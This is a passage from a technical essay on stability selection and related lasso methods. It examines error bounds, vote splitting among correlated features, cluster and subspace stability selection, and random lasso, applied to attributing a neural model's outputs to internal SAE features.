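Internal features are unlikely to meet the exchangeability condition, partly because they fire at very different rates. Suppose an SAE feature is active on 3 inputs out of 1,000. A random half of the inputs misses all three about one time in eight, and the lasso then cannot select the feature because its column is all zeros. This almost never happens to a feature that is active on half the inputs. The two features would therefore generally have different chances of selection even if neither were related to the output.

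The other reason is that internal features are correlated in clusters. In the word data that Prieto and colleagues studied, "December" tends to occur with "Christmas". If a model's output depends on a feature for "Christmas", a feature for "December" is a likely proxy, whereas most other features are not. This difference comes from the text, so collecting more inputs of the same kind will not remove it.

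### A stable selection with ten false features

A failed assumption does not necessarily make a bound false. But it's easy to construct a case where this one is badly wrong. Take the earlier settings, p = 512, q = 16 and τ = 0.9, for which the bound is 0.625. Suppose that the base selector behaves like this:

| Features | Number | Chance of selection on a random half | Average number picked on a half | Average number finally kept |
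|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 6 | 100% | 6 | 6 |
| Null proxies | 10 | 95% | 9.5 | about 9.9 |
| Other null features | 496 | about 0.1% | 0.5 | close to 0 |

The selector picks 16 features on average, as required. It does far better than random guessing, picking 6 used features for every 10 null ones, compared with 6 for every 506 among the candidates. Exchangeability is the only assumption that fails, yet the final selection contains about ten null features, 16 times the bound.

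The figure of 9.9 assumes 100 halves and a 95 per cent chance of selection for each proxy in every dataset. In practice, some datasets might favour one proxy and some another. But if the selector misses a proxy on 5 per cent of halves overall, then in at least half of all datasets it misses that proxy on at most 10 per cent of halves. The expected number of false selections is therefore at least five, however the misses are distributed.

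The error is in step 2 of the proof. Null features have an average selection probability of 10/506, or about 2 per cent, which is below q/p as step 1 requires. But ten of them have a probability of 95 per cent and the other 496 have a probability of 0.1 per cent, so the average doesn't describe either group well.

Running more subsamples would only estimate the proxies' frequencies more precisely. Raising the threshold to 0.96 would remove most of the proxies in this example, but only because the used features are assumed to have a frequency of exactly 100 per cent. The frequencies alone don't show which of the 16 features the model uses.

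### How often the bound fails in practice

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested their bound on two real gene datasets, with 660 and 4,088 features, for which they thought exchangeability very unlikely. They generated outcomes from 1 to 12 randomly chosen features. Unlike in the shuffled-gene test, the null features kept their natural correlations with the features that generated the outcomes. The average number of false selections was still well controlled. They set τ to 0.6 and q to √(0.8p), and give the limit as 2.5 false selections, although their formula gives 4.

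The bound can still hold when exchangeability fails moderately, because it is usually loose. In *Integrated path stability selection*, Melikechi and Miller (2024) simulated 1,000 independent features, of which 20 were used. The standard versions of stability selection usually made no false selections, even when the target allowed several. In another of their simulations, where neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.9, only a small proportion of null features were picked more often than a condition similar to the one in step 2 allows. This is only partly reassuring, because just 2 per cent of the null features break the limit in the 512-feature example.

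Nouraie and colleagues designed a simulation to make the bound fail. The outcome depended on five of 1,000 features, which were uncorrelated with one another and had coefficients of −4, −2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. They added a null feature whose correlations with the five were 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. None of these is high, so a search for near-duplicates would not have flagged it. But together the five features account for 83 per cent of its variance, and it violates the irrepresentable condition. The lasso falsely selected it more often as the data increased, on 42 per cent of half-samples with 100 observations, 75 per cent with 200 and 79 per cent with 400.

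To test the bound itself, they had the base selector take a fixed number of features on each half, between 5 and 40, with one or five such null features present. Ordinary stability selection made more false selections than the bound allows in 21 of 240 settings, and in 19 of those 21 the features had no measurement error. Most of the other settings included measurement error, which made the null feature less likely to be picked. The overall failure rate of 9 per cent therefore depends heavily on the mix of settings. It understates the risk for internal features, because researchers can read activations from a model almost exactly.

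### Complementary pairs

Shah and Samworth (2013), in *Variable selection with error control*, prove a bound that does not assume exchangeability. They draw two halves of the data at a time, with no observations in common, rather than drawing each half separately, and run the base selector on both. They recommend 50 of these complementary pairs, which again means 100 runs. Their bound holds for any number of pairs, even one, whereas Meinshausen and Bühlmann's theorem applies to the average over every possible half.

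Write p_k for the chance that the base selector picks feature k on a random half, averaged over datasets as well as halves. For any threshold τ above ½, Shah and Samworth show that

P(the method keeps feature k) ≤ p_k² / (2τ − 1)

The argument is the same as in steps 3 and 4 above. For each pair, let a be 1 if the selector picks the feature on the first half and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for the second half. Since (1 − a)(1 − b) cannot be negative, ab is at least a + b − 1. Averaging over the pairs shows that a feature with a frequency of at least τ was picked on both halves in at least a fraction 2τ − 1 of the pairs. Because the halves are independent, the expected fraction of such pairs is p_k². For τ > 1/2, Markov's inequality then bounds the probability that the feature's frequency reaches τ by p_k²/(2τ − 1).

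This inequality concerns one feature at a time, so it does not matter whether other features behave in the same way. Meinshausen and Bühlmann needed exchangeability in order to show that p_k is at most q/p for every null feature. Shah and Samworth do not try to show this. They choose a cutoff θ and state the result only for the features with p_k ≤ θ:

E(number of these features kept) ≤ θ/(2τ − 1) × E(number of these features picked on one half)

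The natural cutoff is θ = q/p, the average chance of selection. If a selector picks q = 50 out of p = 1,000 features and the threshold is 0.6, then θ is 0.05 and the multiplier is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. Among features with a below-average chance of selection, the method therefore keeps, on average, at most a quarter as many as the selector picks on one half of the data.

The drawback is that the theorem is no longer about null features. In the 512-feature example, θ is 1/32. The 496 unrelated null features are below this cutoff, and the selector picks an average of 0.5 of them on each half, so the method keeps at most (1/32)/0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.02 of them on average. The ten proxies are above the cutoff, so this bound does not apply to them. The inequality for single features does apply, but its upper limit on each proxy's chance of being kept is 0.95²/0.8 ≈ 1.13, which is uninformative because a probability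 cannot exceed 1.

Shah and Samworth also bound the opposite error, missing a feature that the selector usually picks. For thresholds below ½, the chance of missing feature k is at most (1 − p_k)²/(1 − 2τ). At τ = 0.4, the method has at most a 1.25 per cent chance of missing each proxy. Consistent with this, they treat the selection probabilities as the basic quantities and argue that precisely defining "signal" and "noise" variables does not help in understanding the method. A high selection frequency is evidence that the base selector would probably pick the feature again from a fresh sample of half the size.

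The two theorems are easy to confuse because they can produce the same number. Researchers do not know which features are below the cutoff, so Shah and Samworth suggest replacing the unknown quantities in their basic bound with p and q. With θ = q/p, this turns the bound back into q²/(p(2τ − 1)), which is 0.625 in the example. That is a correct limit on features with a below-average chance of selection, but as a limit on null features it is wrong by a factor of 16.

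*SeqMaestro* (2026), a system that derives biological hypotheses from DNA and RNA sequences, uses complementary pairs and correctly describes the bound as a limit on features whose chance of selection is at most q/p. It also notes that the bound is informative only with many candidates. For example, if a selector picks 5 out of 10 features and the threshold is 0.6, the bound is 12.5, more than the number of candidates. A researcher comparing a dozen attention heads would learn nothing from the bound, but one comparing thousands of SAE features could get a small bound.

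The inequality for single features also helps to separate the two reasons why internal features are not exchangeable. Adding it up over all null features gives a bound that is always valid:

E(V) ≤ Σ p_k² / (2τ − 1), summed over the null features

Suppose that nearly all of the 512 features are null and that each has the same 1/32 chance of selection. The sum gives 0.625, as before. If half of them fire so rarely that the selector never picks them, and the other half have twice the chance, the bound doubles to 1.25. With the ten proxies, it rises to 11.3. Unequal firing rates of this kind therefore raise the bound only modestly, while a few strong proxies can make the original bound useless. Nouraie and colleagues prove a version of this sum for their own method. But calculating it requires knowing which features are null, which is what the researcher was trying to find out.

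### Tighter bounds under shape assumptions

Markov's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution, in which a feature is picked on both halves in either none of the pairs or exactly a share 2τ − 1 of them. Real selection frequencies look nothing like this, so Shah and Samworth add an assumption about how the share of pairs in which a feature is picked on both halves is distributed. If that distribution has a single peak, the factor in the bound falls from 1/(2τ − 1) = 1.25 to 0.43 at a threshold of τ = 0.9 with 50 pairs. A stronger assumption, r-concavity, also restricts how the distribution's tail can fall away and gives a tighter bound, which has to be computed numerically.

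The improvement lets researchers lower the threshold and keep more features for the same error limit. Shah and Samworth tested it on 1,908 gene measurements from 62 samples of colon tissue, repeatedly training on 50 samples and testing on the other 12. With the selector picking 8 genes at a time and an error limit of 0.5, the method kept an average of 1.1 genes under the worst-case bound and 5.1 under the r-concave bound. The larger sets also classified the held-out samples more accurately. In simulations, the r-concave bound failed in only one of the settings they report, where the average error was 1.034 against a limit of 1.

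These bounds still apply only to features with a low chance of selection. Correlation also makes the bounds less useful, because it spreads the features' chances of selection between 0 and 1, and the bounds work best when most of those chances are close to the cutoff. Shah and Samworth found that the method lost some power in simulations where the correlation parameter was 0.75 or more.

Melikechi and Miller get much smaller bounds by changing the score. They transform a feature's frequency f at each penalty into (2f − 1)³, or zero if f is below ½, and average the results across the penalties instead of taking the highest frequency. With many subsamples and a single penalty, the bound is proportional to q⁶/p⁵ instead of q²/p. On the colon data, with a target of half a false selection, this method selected 16 genes and Meinshausen and Bühlmann's selected one. A literature search linked all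 16 to colon cancer, but it would probably link many proxies to it too, because genes that are active together tend to appear in the same studies.

The new bound assumes that the selector picks each null feature on both halves of a pair with probability at most (q/p)², and makes similar assumptions about several pairs together. This is weaker than exchangeability, but the proxies violate it just as badly. In the 512-feature example, with 50 pairs and the score that corresponds to a frequency of 0.9, the bound falls from 0.625 to about 0.0004, but the method would still keep about ten null features. Melikechi and Miller acknowledge that the condition tends to fail when null features are highly correlated with features the model uses.

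*Causal Stability Selection* (Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi, 2026) extends this approach to outcomes that researchers cannot observe directly, such as how much a treatment helps each patient. It estimates the outcome on one part of the data, selects features on another, and proves a new bound for finite samples. The bound still assumes, though only on average, that the selector picks null features no more often than random guessing would.

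### Changing the base selector

If the base selector keeps picking proxies, a different one might avoid them. Nouraie and colleagues add random noise to the features before each run. On average, this affects the lasso like a penalty on squared coefficients, which turns it into the elastic net. They found that the noise itself was unnecessary. With 400 observations and one misleading null feature, ordinary stability selection included that feature in 73 per cent of datasets and recovered exactly the five used features in 26.5 per cent. With the elastic net as the base selector, these figures were 2 and 79.5 per cent. Nouraie and colleagues set the threshold in these runs at the largest gap between selection frequencies, a rule that their error bound does not cover.

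The squared penalty helps here because it makes the selection depend more on each feature's own correlation with the outcome. The null feature's correlations with the five used features partly cancel out because two of the coefficients are negative. In another design, the plain lasso found exactly the right features in 34 to 45 per cent of single runs, but with the extra noise the success rate fell towards zero as the sample grew. A researcher would need to know how the null features relate to the used ones to tell which case applies.

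Another option is to start with a procedure that already controls the false discovery rate (the expected share of false features among those selected) and use repetition only to make its results more stable. Sun, Cai and Zhong (2025) do this in *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* for procedures with random steps, such as knockoffs, which compare each feature with a synthetic copy. They run the procedure many times, combine each feature's scores into a single ranking, and keep as many of the top features as the procedure selected on average. They prove that this keeps the false discovery rate below the chosen level as the sample grows, provided the original procedure does so and some further conditions hold.

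Combining repeated analyses can also break a guarantee that each analysis satisfies on its own. *The stable false discovery rate* (Ramdas, 2026) gives an example with 20 analyses of the same data. All 20 select one true feature, and one analysis, which varies at random from dataset to dataset, also selects two null features. Each analysis has a false discovery rate of 2/3 × 1/20, or 3.3 per cent. The selection frequencies are 1 for the true feature and 0.05 for each null feature, so if we treat them as shares of credit, null features receive 0.1 out of 1.1, or 9.1 per cent. This is higher than 3.3 per cent because the analysis with the errors also selected the most features, so it contributed the most to the total.

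Ramdas corrects this by dividing each analysis's selections by the number of features it selected before averaging. The true feature then scores 29/30 and the null features 1/60 each, which brings the null share back to 3.3 per cent. In general, the corrected scores' error rate equals the average of the individual analyses' error rates, however strongly the analyses depend on one another, so the scores can be no better than the analyses behind them. In the 512-feature example, the selector picks 16 features on an average half, ten of them null, so the corrected scores would give null features roughly five-eighths of the credit.

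Ramdas also tested whether features with high scores hold up in new data. He analysed 7,129 gene-expression probes from 38 leukaemia patients in 120 ways, varying the patients included, the statistical test and the correction for background noise, then checked the results in a separate group of 34 patients. The findings replicated for 51.3 per cent of the probes with scores above 0.75, but only 5.5 per cent of those with scores up to 0.25. A proxy for the relevant gene would also replicate if its correlation with that gene were similar in both groups.

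## What happens to near-duplicate features, and does pooling them help?

The error bounds for stability selection limit how many features it wrongly keeps, but near-duplicates can make it drop features that matter. If the base selector picks one near-duplicate on some halves of the data and the other on the rest, neither may reach the threshold. The method then drops both, even though the selector picked one of them every time. This is called vote splitting, and the usual remedy is to pool the near-duplicates and count their selections together.

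### How votes split

Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove that vote splitting happens in a model with three candidate features. The outcome is

Y = bZ + X3 + noise

where Z and X3 are independent with variance 1, and b is slightly above 1. Nobody observes Z. The researcher sees X3 and two proxies for Z, X1 = Z + ζ1 and X2 = Z + ζ2, whose small errors are independent and have the same variance. Either proxy alone predicts Y better than X3 does, as long as b² is greater than 1 plus the error variance. The best pair is one proxy and X3, because a second proxy adds almost nothing.

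The base selector takes the first two features to enter the lasso as the penalty falls. Faletto and Bien show that it picks X1 then X3 with probability at least ½ minus a term that vanishes as the sample grows, and that the same holds for X2 then X3. The selection frequency of X3 therefore tends to 1, while the average frequency of each proxy, X1 or X2, tends to ½, so stability selection ranks X3 first even though it is the weaker signal.

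To follow the proof, let r1, r2 and r3 be the features' sample correlations with Y, and ρ the correlation between the proxies.

1. The first feature to enter is the one most correlated with Y. The proxies are symmetrical, so X1 beats X2 exactly half the time.
2. Suppose X1 enters. As the penalty falls further, X1's coefficient grows and explains more of Y. By the time X1's correlation with the unexplained part has fallen by d, X2's has fallen by ρd, because the proxies share most of their variation.
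3. X2 can enter only when it has caught up with X1, which happens at d = (r1 − r2)/(1 − ρ). X3 is almost uncorrelated with X1, so its own correlation hardly falls, and it catches up at about d = r1 − r3.
4. X3 therefore enters second if (r1 − r2)/(1 − ρ) is greater than r1 − r3. X1's lead over X2 is a small accident of sampling, but 1 − ρ is small too.

Two assumptions make this inequality almost certain in large samples. The proxies' error variance shrinks as the sample grows, so their correlation rises towards 1 (about 0.991 at 100,000 observations and 0.997 at a million). The coefficient b must also lie in an interval that shrinks towards 1, which keeps r1 − r3 small. When the noise variance is 1, the theorem's conditions require at least about 59,000 observations in each half. Convergence is also slow, since going from a million observations to a hundred million only halves the error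 term. The theorem therefore proves that vote splitting can occur, but it doesn't establish how often it occurs in samples of ordinary size.

If the correlation stays fixed below 1, more data eventually reverses the result. The lead r1 − r2 has a typical size of √(2(1 − ρ)(1 − r²)/n), where r is a proxy's true correlation with Y, so the left side of the inequality shrinks towards zero while the right side does not. For b = 1.5, a noise variance of 1 and ρ = 0.99, the average frequencies are roughly:

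| Observations in each half | X3 | Each proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 99% |

With 10,000 observations, the selector nearly always picks both proxies and, since it can take only two features, leaves out X3.

Each proxy's share of the selections averages ½ across datasets, but it can be far from ½ in any one dataset. All the halves come from the same data, so a proxy that leads in the full dataset will lead in most of the halves. Suppose the selector always picks the proxy with the higher sample correlation. In large samples, the lead on a random half equals the lead on the full data plus an independent error of equal variance. If X1's lead on the full data is z standard deviations, X1 leads on a share Φ(z) of the halves, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since z is standard normal across datasets, that share is equally likely to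 fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

In 20 per cent of datasets, one of two interchangeable proxies has a selection frequency of at least 0.9. At a threshold of 0.6, stability selection keeps exactly one of them in 80 per cent of datasets. A new dataset would be equally likely to favour either proxy, so a high frequency for one member of a tightly correlated pair can be due to chance alone.

### Ten proxies and ten weaker features

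Faletto and Bien also simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 200 observations of 100 features. Ten features were proxies for a hidden variable whose coefficient was 1.5, and each had a correlation of 0.9 with it. Ten others affected the outcome directly, with coefficients falling from 1 to 0.32, and the remaining 80 were irrelevant. They chose the lasso's penalty by cross-validation.

In the dataset that Faletto and Bien plot, the proxies carried the strongest signal but had lower selection frequencies than many of the weaker features. Across the simulation, stability selection tended to leave out every proxy, and at most model sizes it predicted worse than the plain lasso. Yet at most sizes its selections were the most consistent from one dataset to the next, because it kept selecting the same weaker features.

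### How many inputs it takes to separate twins

In Faletto and Bien's model nothing distinguishes the two proxies, so no amount of data could show that one of them is the right choice. For model A there is a right choice, X1, and more data can reveal it as long as ρ is below 1. With the inflation factor 1/(1 − ρ²) from the running example, each estimated coefficient has a variance of about

σ² / (n(1 − ρ²))

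where σ² is the variance of whatever the fit leaves unexplained. With σ = 1, a standard error of 0.1 requires roughly these numbers of inputs:

| Correlation | Inputs for one regression | Inputs for the same precision on each half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 530 | 1,050 |
| 0.99 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.999 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

Model A has a coefficient of 0 on X2 and model B has a coefficient of ½, so a standard error of 0.1 would be small enough to tell them apart easily. With 100 inputs and a correlation of 0.99, the standard error is 0.71. With half the inputs (50), it is 1.0, twice the difference the researcher is trying to detect.

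With more than two features, ρ² becomes R², the share of a feature's variance that all the other features together explain (SSCC's *No Multicollinearity*, a university guide to regression). R² can be high even when no correlation between two features is, as with the misleading null feature in *2D Stability Selection*. In a regression on thousands of SAE features, many combinations of features could produce a high R² this way.

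When the target is the model's own output, σ comes from the other components' contributions and any non-linear effects of the features. Adding more components to the regression reduces σ, but it can also raise R².

The omitted part may also be slightly correlated with the features, and then more data does not help. Suppose the output is X1 + W, where W is a component missing from the regression. W is uncorrelated with X1 but has a covariance of 0.01 with X2. At ρ = 0.99, the coefficients converge to

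X1: 1 − 0.99 × 0.01/0.0199 ≈ 0.50

X2: 0.01/0.0199 ≈ 0.50

These are model B's coefficients, even though the model doesn't use X2. They give the best linear prediction from the two features, so they describe the data correctly. A larger sample would only make the estimates more precise. Winship and Western argue more generally that a larger sample is only part of the answer to near-collinearity, because near-collinearity also makes estimates more sensitive to small errors in model specification.

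### Counting selections by cluster

Faletto and Bien's remedy, cluster stability selection, starts with the features divided into non-overlapping clusters. It runs the base selector on the original features, using pairs of complementary halves of the data, and counts a cluster as selected whenever the selector picks at least one of its members. In the model with two proxies, the selector picks one proxy or the other on each half, so the cluster {X1, X2} has a selection frequency close to 1. In the simulation with ten proxies, the cluster's frequency was exactly 1 in most datasets.

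The method then replaces each selected cluster with a weighted average of its members. The weights can be equal, proportional to the members' selection frequencies, or placed entirely on the most frequently selected member. Faletto and Bien prove that the best weights for prediction are inversely proportional to each proxy's error variance, so proxies with error variances of 0.1 and 0.4 would get weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

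The frequencies are only a rough substitute for these ideal weights, but they worked well when the proxies differed in quality. Weighting by frequency gave the best predictions in a simulation with five strong proxies and ten weak ones. It also did best at predicting flowering time from 1,000 genetic variants in real data from 1,058 thale cress plants.

The argument for averaging assumes that the outcome depends on a hidden quantity that the cluster's members merely measure. But inside a network, a later layer may read one particular member. The average (X1 + X2)/2 is model B's output, so it predicts model A's output almost perfectly but gives X2 half the credit. Averaging can also erase a real dependence. If a model outputs X1 − X2, the equal-weight average is exactly uncorrelated with its output.

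### What the error bound covers after pooling

Shah and Samworth's bound also applies to clusters of features, where it limits how many clusters with a low chance of selection the method keeps. The same proof works because it uses only whether each cluster is selected on each half of the data. The bound therefore holds for any division into clusters, including a meaningless one.

It also counts errors by cluster. The earlier example had 512 candidates, including six used features and ten proxies. If each proxy shares a cluster with the feature it stands for, the method would keep six clusters containing all 16 features, and none of the clusters would be false. This is an improvement only if the researcher reports six groups, rather than 16 features that the model uses.

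A large cluster can be easier to select by accident than a single feature, because it has more chances of selection. If each of 20 null features has a 1/32 chance of selection on a half of the data, and the selections are independent, the selector has a 47 per cent chance of picking at least one. At a threshold of 0.9, Shah and Samworth's inequality then limits the probability of keeping the cluster to 0.47²/0.8, or about 28 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for a single null feature. Correlated features usually compete for the same selections, so the real figure for the cluster would probably be lower.

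### Where the clusters come from

A researcher may know the clusters in advance, as when several instruments measure the same quantity. Otherwise, the researcher has to estimate them from the data. For the thale cress data, Faletto and Bien used single-linkage hierarchical clustering with a correlation cutoff of 0.5. This method repeatedly merges the closest groups, and one pair of features that meets the cutoff, with one feature in each group, is enough to merge two groups. A chain of such pairs can put two uncorrelated features in one cluster. For instance, X and Y would share a cluster if each had a correlation of 0.6 with a third feature, even if they had no correlation with each other.

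In *Correlated variables in regression*, Bühlmann, Rütimann and colleagues (2012) proposed an earlier approach that pools features before selection. It clusters the features, then either runs the lasso on one representative of each cluster or uses the group lasso, which keeps or drops whole clusters. In Faletto and Bien's ten-proxy simulation, averaging after selection gave better predictions and more stable selections than running the lasso on cluster averages, with both methods given the correct clusters.

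Gauraha and Parui (2016) argue in *Efficient Clustering of Correlated Variables and Variable Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Models* that clustering very many features is as hard as the original selection problem. They run the lasso first, add any features strongly correlated with the ones it picked, and cluster only this smaller set. This saves work, but the clusters then depend on the outcome and on the same data as the selection. The error bound assumes the clusters are fixed, so a researcher studying a language model would do better to define them on a separate set of texts, which is usually easy to get.

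### Comparing what features can predict

Clustering requires a yes-or-no decision about whether two features belong together. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (Zhang, Bien and Taeb, 2025) replaces this with a continuous measure. The example with two proxies shows why, since the selections {X1, X3} and {X2, X3} share only one feature but give almost the same predictions. *Robust Selection Stability Estimation in Correlated Spaces* (Hamer and Dupont, 2021) addresses a similar problem with a stability index that accounts for contributions shared among several features.

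Over n inputs, each feature is a vector of n values. A set of features S spans a subspace, which contains every prediction that a linear regression on S could make. Let P_S be the projection onto this subspace, the matrix that turns any outcome into its best linear prediction from S. Zhang and colleagues define the similarity of two sets as

similarity(S, T) = trace(P_S P_T)

For two single features this is ρ², which is 0.98 when the correlation is 0.99. If all the features are uncorrelated, it is the number of features the two sets share.

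A feature's stability is its average similarity to the sets of features that the base selector picks on different half-size subsamples, measured by the share of the feature's variance that each set explains. Suppose X1 and X2 each explain 98% of the other's variance, and the selector picks X1 on half of the subsamples and X2 on the rest. Each feature then has a selection frequency of only 0.5 but a stability of (1 + 0.98)/2 = 0.99.

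A set of features must pass a stricter test, because its stability is the lowest stability of any linear combination of its members. For {X1, X2}, the least stable combination is X1 − X2, with a stability of (1 − ρ)/2 = 0.005, so the method treats the pair as redundant.

Feature subspace stability selection builds a set by adding randomly chosen features one at a time while the set's stability stays above a threshold. When it can't add any more, it stores the set and starts again. It therefore returns several alternative sets, such as {X1, X3} and {X2, X3}, instead of a single list. Zhang and colleagues applied it to gene activity in 189 breast tumours and found triples of genes that could replace one another in prediction. Two of these triples were identical except that one contained EIF4G1 and the other contained TOP1, two genes with a correlation of 0.926.

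### How much better the predictions are

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on a synthetic dataset with 100 observations of 82 features. Eight features each had two near-copies, with a correlation of about 0.98. Two further pairs of features each came with a noisy sum and a noisy difference. These 12 original features generated the outcome, and another 50 were irrelevant. The base selector was best-subset regression, which looks for the best-fitting set of a given size. With a threshold of 0.8, the results were:

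| Method | Features kept | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Stability selection | 0 | 17.38 |
| Cluster stability selection | 8 | 9.20 |
| Feature subspace stability selection | 12 | 0.32 |

Ordinary stability selection selected no features, so its error is that of predicting the average. Clustering probably fell short because the sums and differences have correlations of only about 0.7 in absolute value with the original features. Zhang and colleagues required 0.8 for a cluster, so selections within these blocks were still split between correlated features.

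The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage because it fixes one high threshold and leaves out the plain base selector. In a second test, with 200 features and weaker signals, Zhang and colleagues chose each method's threshold on held-out data. Plain best-subset regression and the subspace method built on it both had a test error of 0.19, compared with 0.26 for cluster stability selection and 0.34 for ordinary stability selection. With the lasso as the base selector, all three methods matched the plain lasso's error of 0.19.

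The subspace method reduced the average number of false selections from 0.77 to 0.08 for best-subset regression and from 4.52 to 0.90 for the lasso. With the lasso, however, clustering did about as well (0.91), and ordinary stability selection was only slightly worse (1.07).

These counts use the same continuous similarity, so if the outcome depends on X1 and a method keeps X2 instead, the choice counts as 0.98 of a correct selection and 0.02 of a false one. A false-selection count near zero is therefore good evidence that the method found the right subspace, but weak evidence that it found the right features.

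### What a pooled selection reveals about a fixed model

Suppose X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.99 and form one cluster. The methods would summarise three different patterns of selection like this:

| What the base selector picks | Frequencies of X1 and X2 | Cluster frequency | Subspace stability of X1 and X2 | Subspace stability of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 on every half | 100% and 0% | 100% | 1.00 and 0.98 | 0 |
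| X1 on half of them, X2 on the rest | 50% and 50% | 100% | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.005 |
| Both on every half | 100% and 100% | 100% | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 |

The cluster frequency is the same in all three rows. It supports the claim that something in the pair reliably helps predict the output, which the individual frequencies in the second row could not support, but it doesn't distinguish model A from model B.

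Model A should produce the pattern in the first row, given plenty of data and a suitable penalty. Cluster stability selection with frequency weights would keep this information, since X1 would get all the weight. The subspace method would discard it, because at a threshold of 0.8 it returns {X1} and {X2} as alternatives, as in the second row, since X2 predicts the output nearly as well. It returns the two features together only in the third row.

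This is by design, and Faletto and Bien acknowledge that someone who cares only about the features in the true data-generating process may not want proxies. Zhang and colleagues consider it unreasonable to aim for the exact features unless the sample is very large or the noise is very low. They aim instead for any set with one feature from each relevant cluster.

They also give conditions under which best-subset regression finds the exact features. 1 − ρ² must be large compared with √(log p/n), up to factors that depend on the size and number of the coefficients. The number of inputs needed would then grow in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ²)². At ρ = 0.99 that is about 2,500 times as many as for uncorrelated features, whereas the simple regression formula gives 50 times. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so 2,500 may be too high. Researchers can run a language model on far more inputs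 than a study of 189 tumours provides, but omitted components remain a problem at any sample size.

### Keeping one member instead

Some methods instead try to make the selector consistently choose one member of each group. *A Stable Lasso* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2025) calls this exclusive selection, as opposed to grouping selection, which keeps all the correlated features that help to predict. Its method ranks the features in a way that takes correlation into account, then multiplies the lasso's penalty on each feature by 1 − 1/rank. The top feature therefore has no penalty, the second has half the normal penalty and the third has two-thirds. This breaks ties the same way every time, but the paper notes that the accuracy of the result still depends on the ranking.

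Nouraie, Smith and Muller (2025), in *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation*, remove the correlation before running the lasso. They put the features in order and replace each one with the part that the earlier features cannot predict. The first feature in a correlated group therefore takes everything that the group has in common. If X2 comes first, model A's output becomes

X1 = 0.99 X2 + 0.14 R

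where R is the standardised remainder of X1. A lasso with a moderate penalty would keep X2 and drop R on virtually every half. The selection would be almost perfectly stable, and it would name the feature that the model ignores.

Their own toy example behaves this way. The outcome depended on the first of five features, and the second was 0.8 times the first. The lasso kept only the first column, even after they swapped the two features so that this column held the one with no effect. To avoid this, they rank the features by predictive power before decorrelating them. Their proof that the lasso then selects the right features assumes that the ranking puts every used feature ahead of the null features that correlate with it. The proof therefore applies to model A only if the ranking already puts X1 ahead of X2.

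## Does leaving out features at random, as random lasso does, separate correlated ones?

Decorrelation gives a group's shared signal to whichever feature comes first, so the result depends on the order. Random lasso needs no order because it runs the lasso many times, each time on a random subset of the features. Each member of a correlated group is sometimes included without the others, which makes random lasso much better at finding several correlated features that all matter. But when a subset leaves out a feature the model uses, its near-duplicate may be the best predictor available, and the lasso selects it instead.

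### Two rounds of random subsets

Wang, Nan and colleagues (2011), in *Random Lasso*, give this procedure:

1. Draw B bootstrap samples by sampling n inputs with replacement from the original n.
2. For each sample, choose q₁ features at random as candidates and run the lasso on those alone. Record a coefficient of zero for every other feature and for any candidate that the lasso drops.
3. Average each feature's coefficient over the B fits. The absolute value of this average is the feature's importance score.
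4. Draw B new bootstrap samples. For each, choose q₂ candidates, with probabilities proportional to their importance scores, and run the lasso again.
5. Average the coefficients from this second round and keep every feature whose average is above 1/n in absolute value.

A null feature's coefficient tends to be small and to change sign between fits, so its average should be close to zero. Wang and colleagues used 200 samples per round and chose q₁, q₂ and the penalty on separate validation data.

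The most relevant simulation of random lasso had 40 features. The outcome depended on ten of them, and every pair of those ten had a correlation of 0.9. Five had a coefficient of 3 and five had a coefficient of −2. With 50 observations, the lasso selected a typical feature from the ten in 35 per cent of runs, the elastic net in 60 per cent and random lasso in 98 per cent. All three methods selected a typical feature from the other 30 in 13 to 20 per cent of runs. Random lasso also gave the features with a coefficient of −2 the correct sign in at least 88 per cent of runs. The elastic net did so in at most 6 per cent, because its squared penalty pulls the coefficients of correlated features towards each other.

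Leaving out features seems to explain why random lasso's results differed from the elastic net's. When Wang and colleagues resampled the observations in a single round but kept every feature in every fit, the results were similar to the elastic net's.

But this simulation didn't test whether random lasso can reject a proxy, because the outcome depended on all ten correlated features and the other 30 were independent of them. In a smaller simulation, used and unused features were correlated, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours. With 50 observations and moderate noise, random lasso selected the unused features in 45 to 68 per cent of runs, compared with 48 to 61 per cent for the lasso.

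In gene data from 50 patients with glioblastoma, a brain cancer, random lasso also gave the genes VSNL1 and BSN large coefficients of opposite sign, although their activity had a correlation of 0.96. Neither the lasso nor the elastic net selected either gene. The model X1 − X2 would produce this pattern, but so could chance in a sample of 50, and nobody knows the true coefficients for these genes.

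### No control over false selections

Wang and colleagues do not prove a limit on the number of false selections, and their cutoff of 1/n makes such a limit unlikely. As the sample size n grows, the noise in an estimated coefficient shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so the cutoff falls faster than the noise it should exclude. Which features pass the cutoff also depends on the output's units, because multiplying the output by ten makes the coefficients ten times larger but leaves the cutoff unchanged.

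Wang, Richardson and Hill (2022), in *Structural randomised selection*, tested random lasso on 300 features unrelated to the outcome. Random lasso kept about 21 of them with 50 observations and 39 with 100, while the plain lasso kept about five and three, respectively.

They also simulated ten blocks of ten features, with a correlation of 0.7 within each block and one used feature per block, plus 200 unrelated features. With 100 observations, random lasso found nearly all ten used features but also kept about 44 unused ones. The lasso did about the same, keeping 42 unused features. We can't attribute these errors to correlation, because random lasso kept about 48 unused features when all 300 were independent. The experiment shows only that leaving out features gave no visible advantage when each block contained a single used feature.

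A calculation with models A and B shows why a proxy can survive. Suppose each of X1 and X2 is a candidate in a random half of the fits, independently of the other, and that we have plenty of data and a very small penalty. For model A, which outputs X1, the lasso gives X1 a coefficient of 1 whenever it is a candidate. It gives X2 a coefficient of 0 when X1 is present and 0.99 when X1 is absent. Averaged over all fits, the coefficients are

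X1: ½ × 1 = 0.50

X2: ¼ × 0.99 ≈ 0.25

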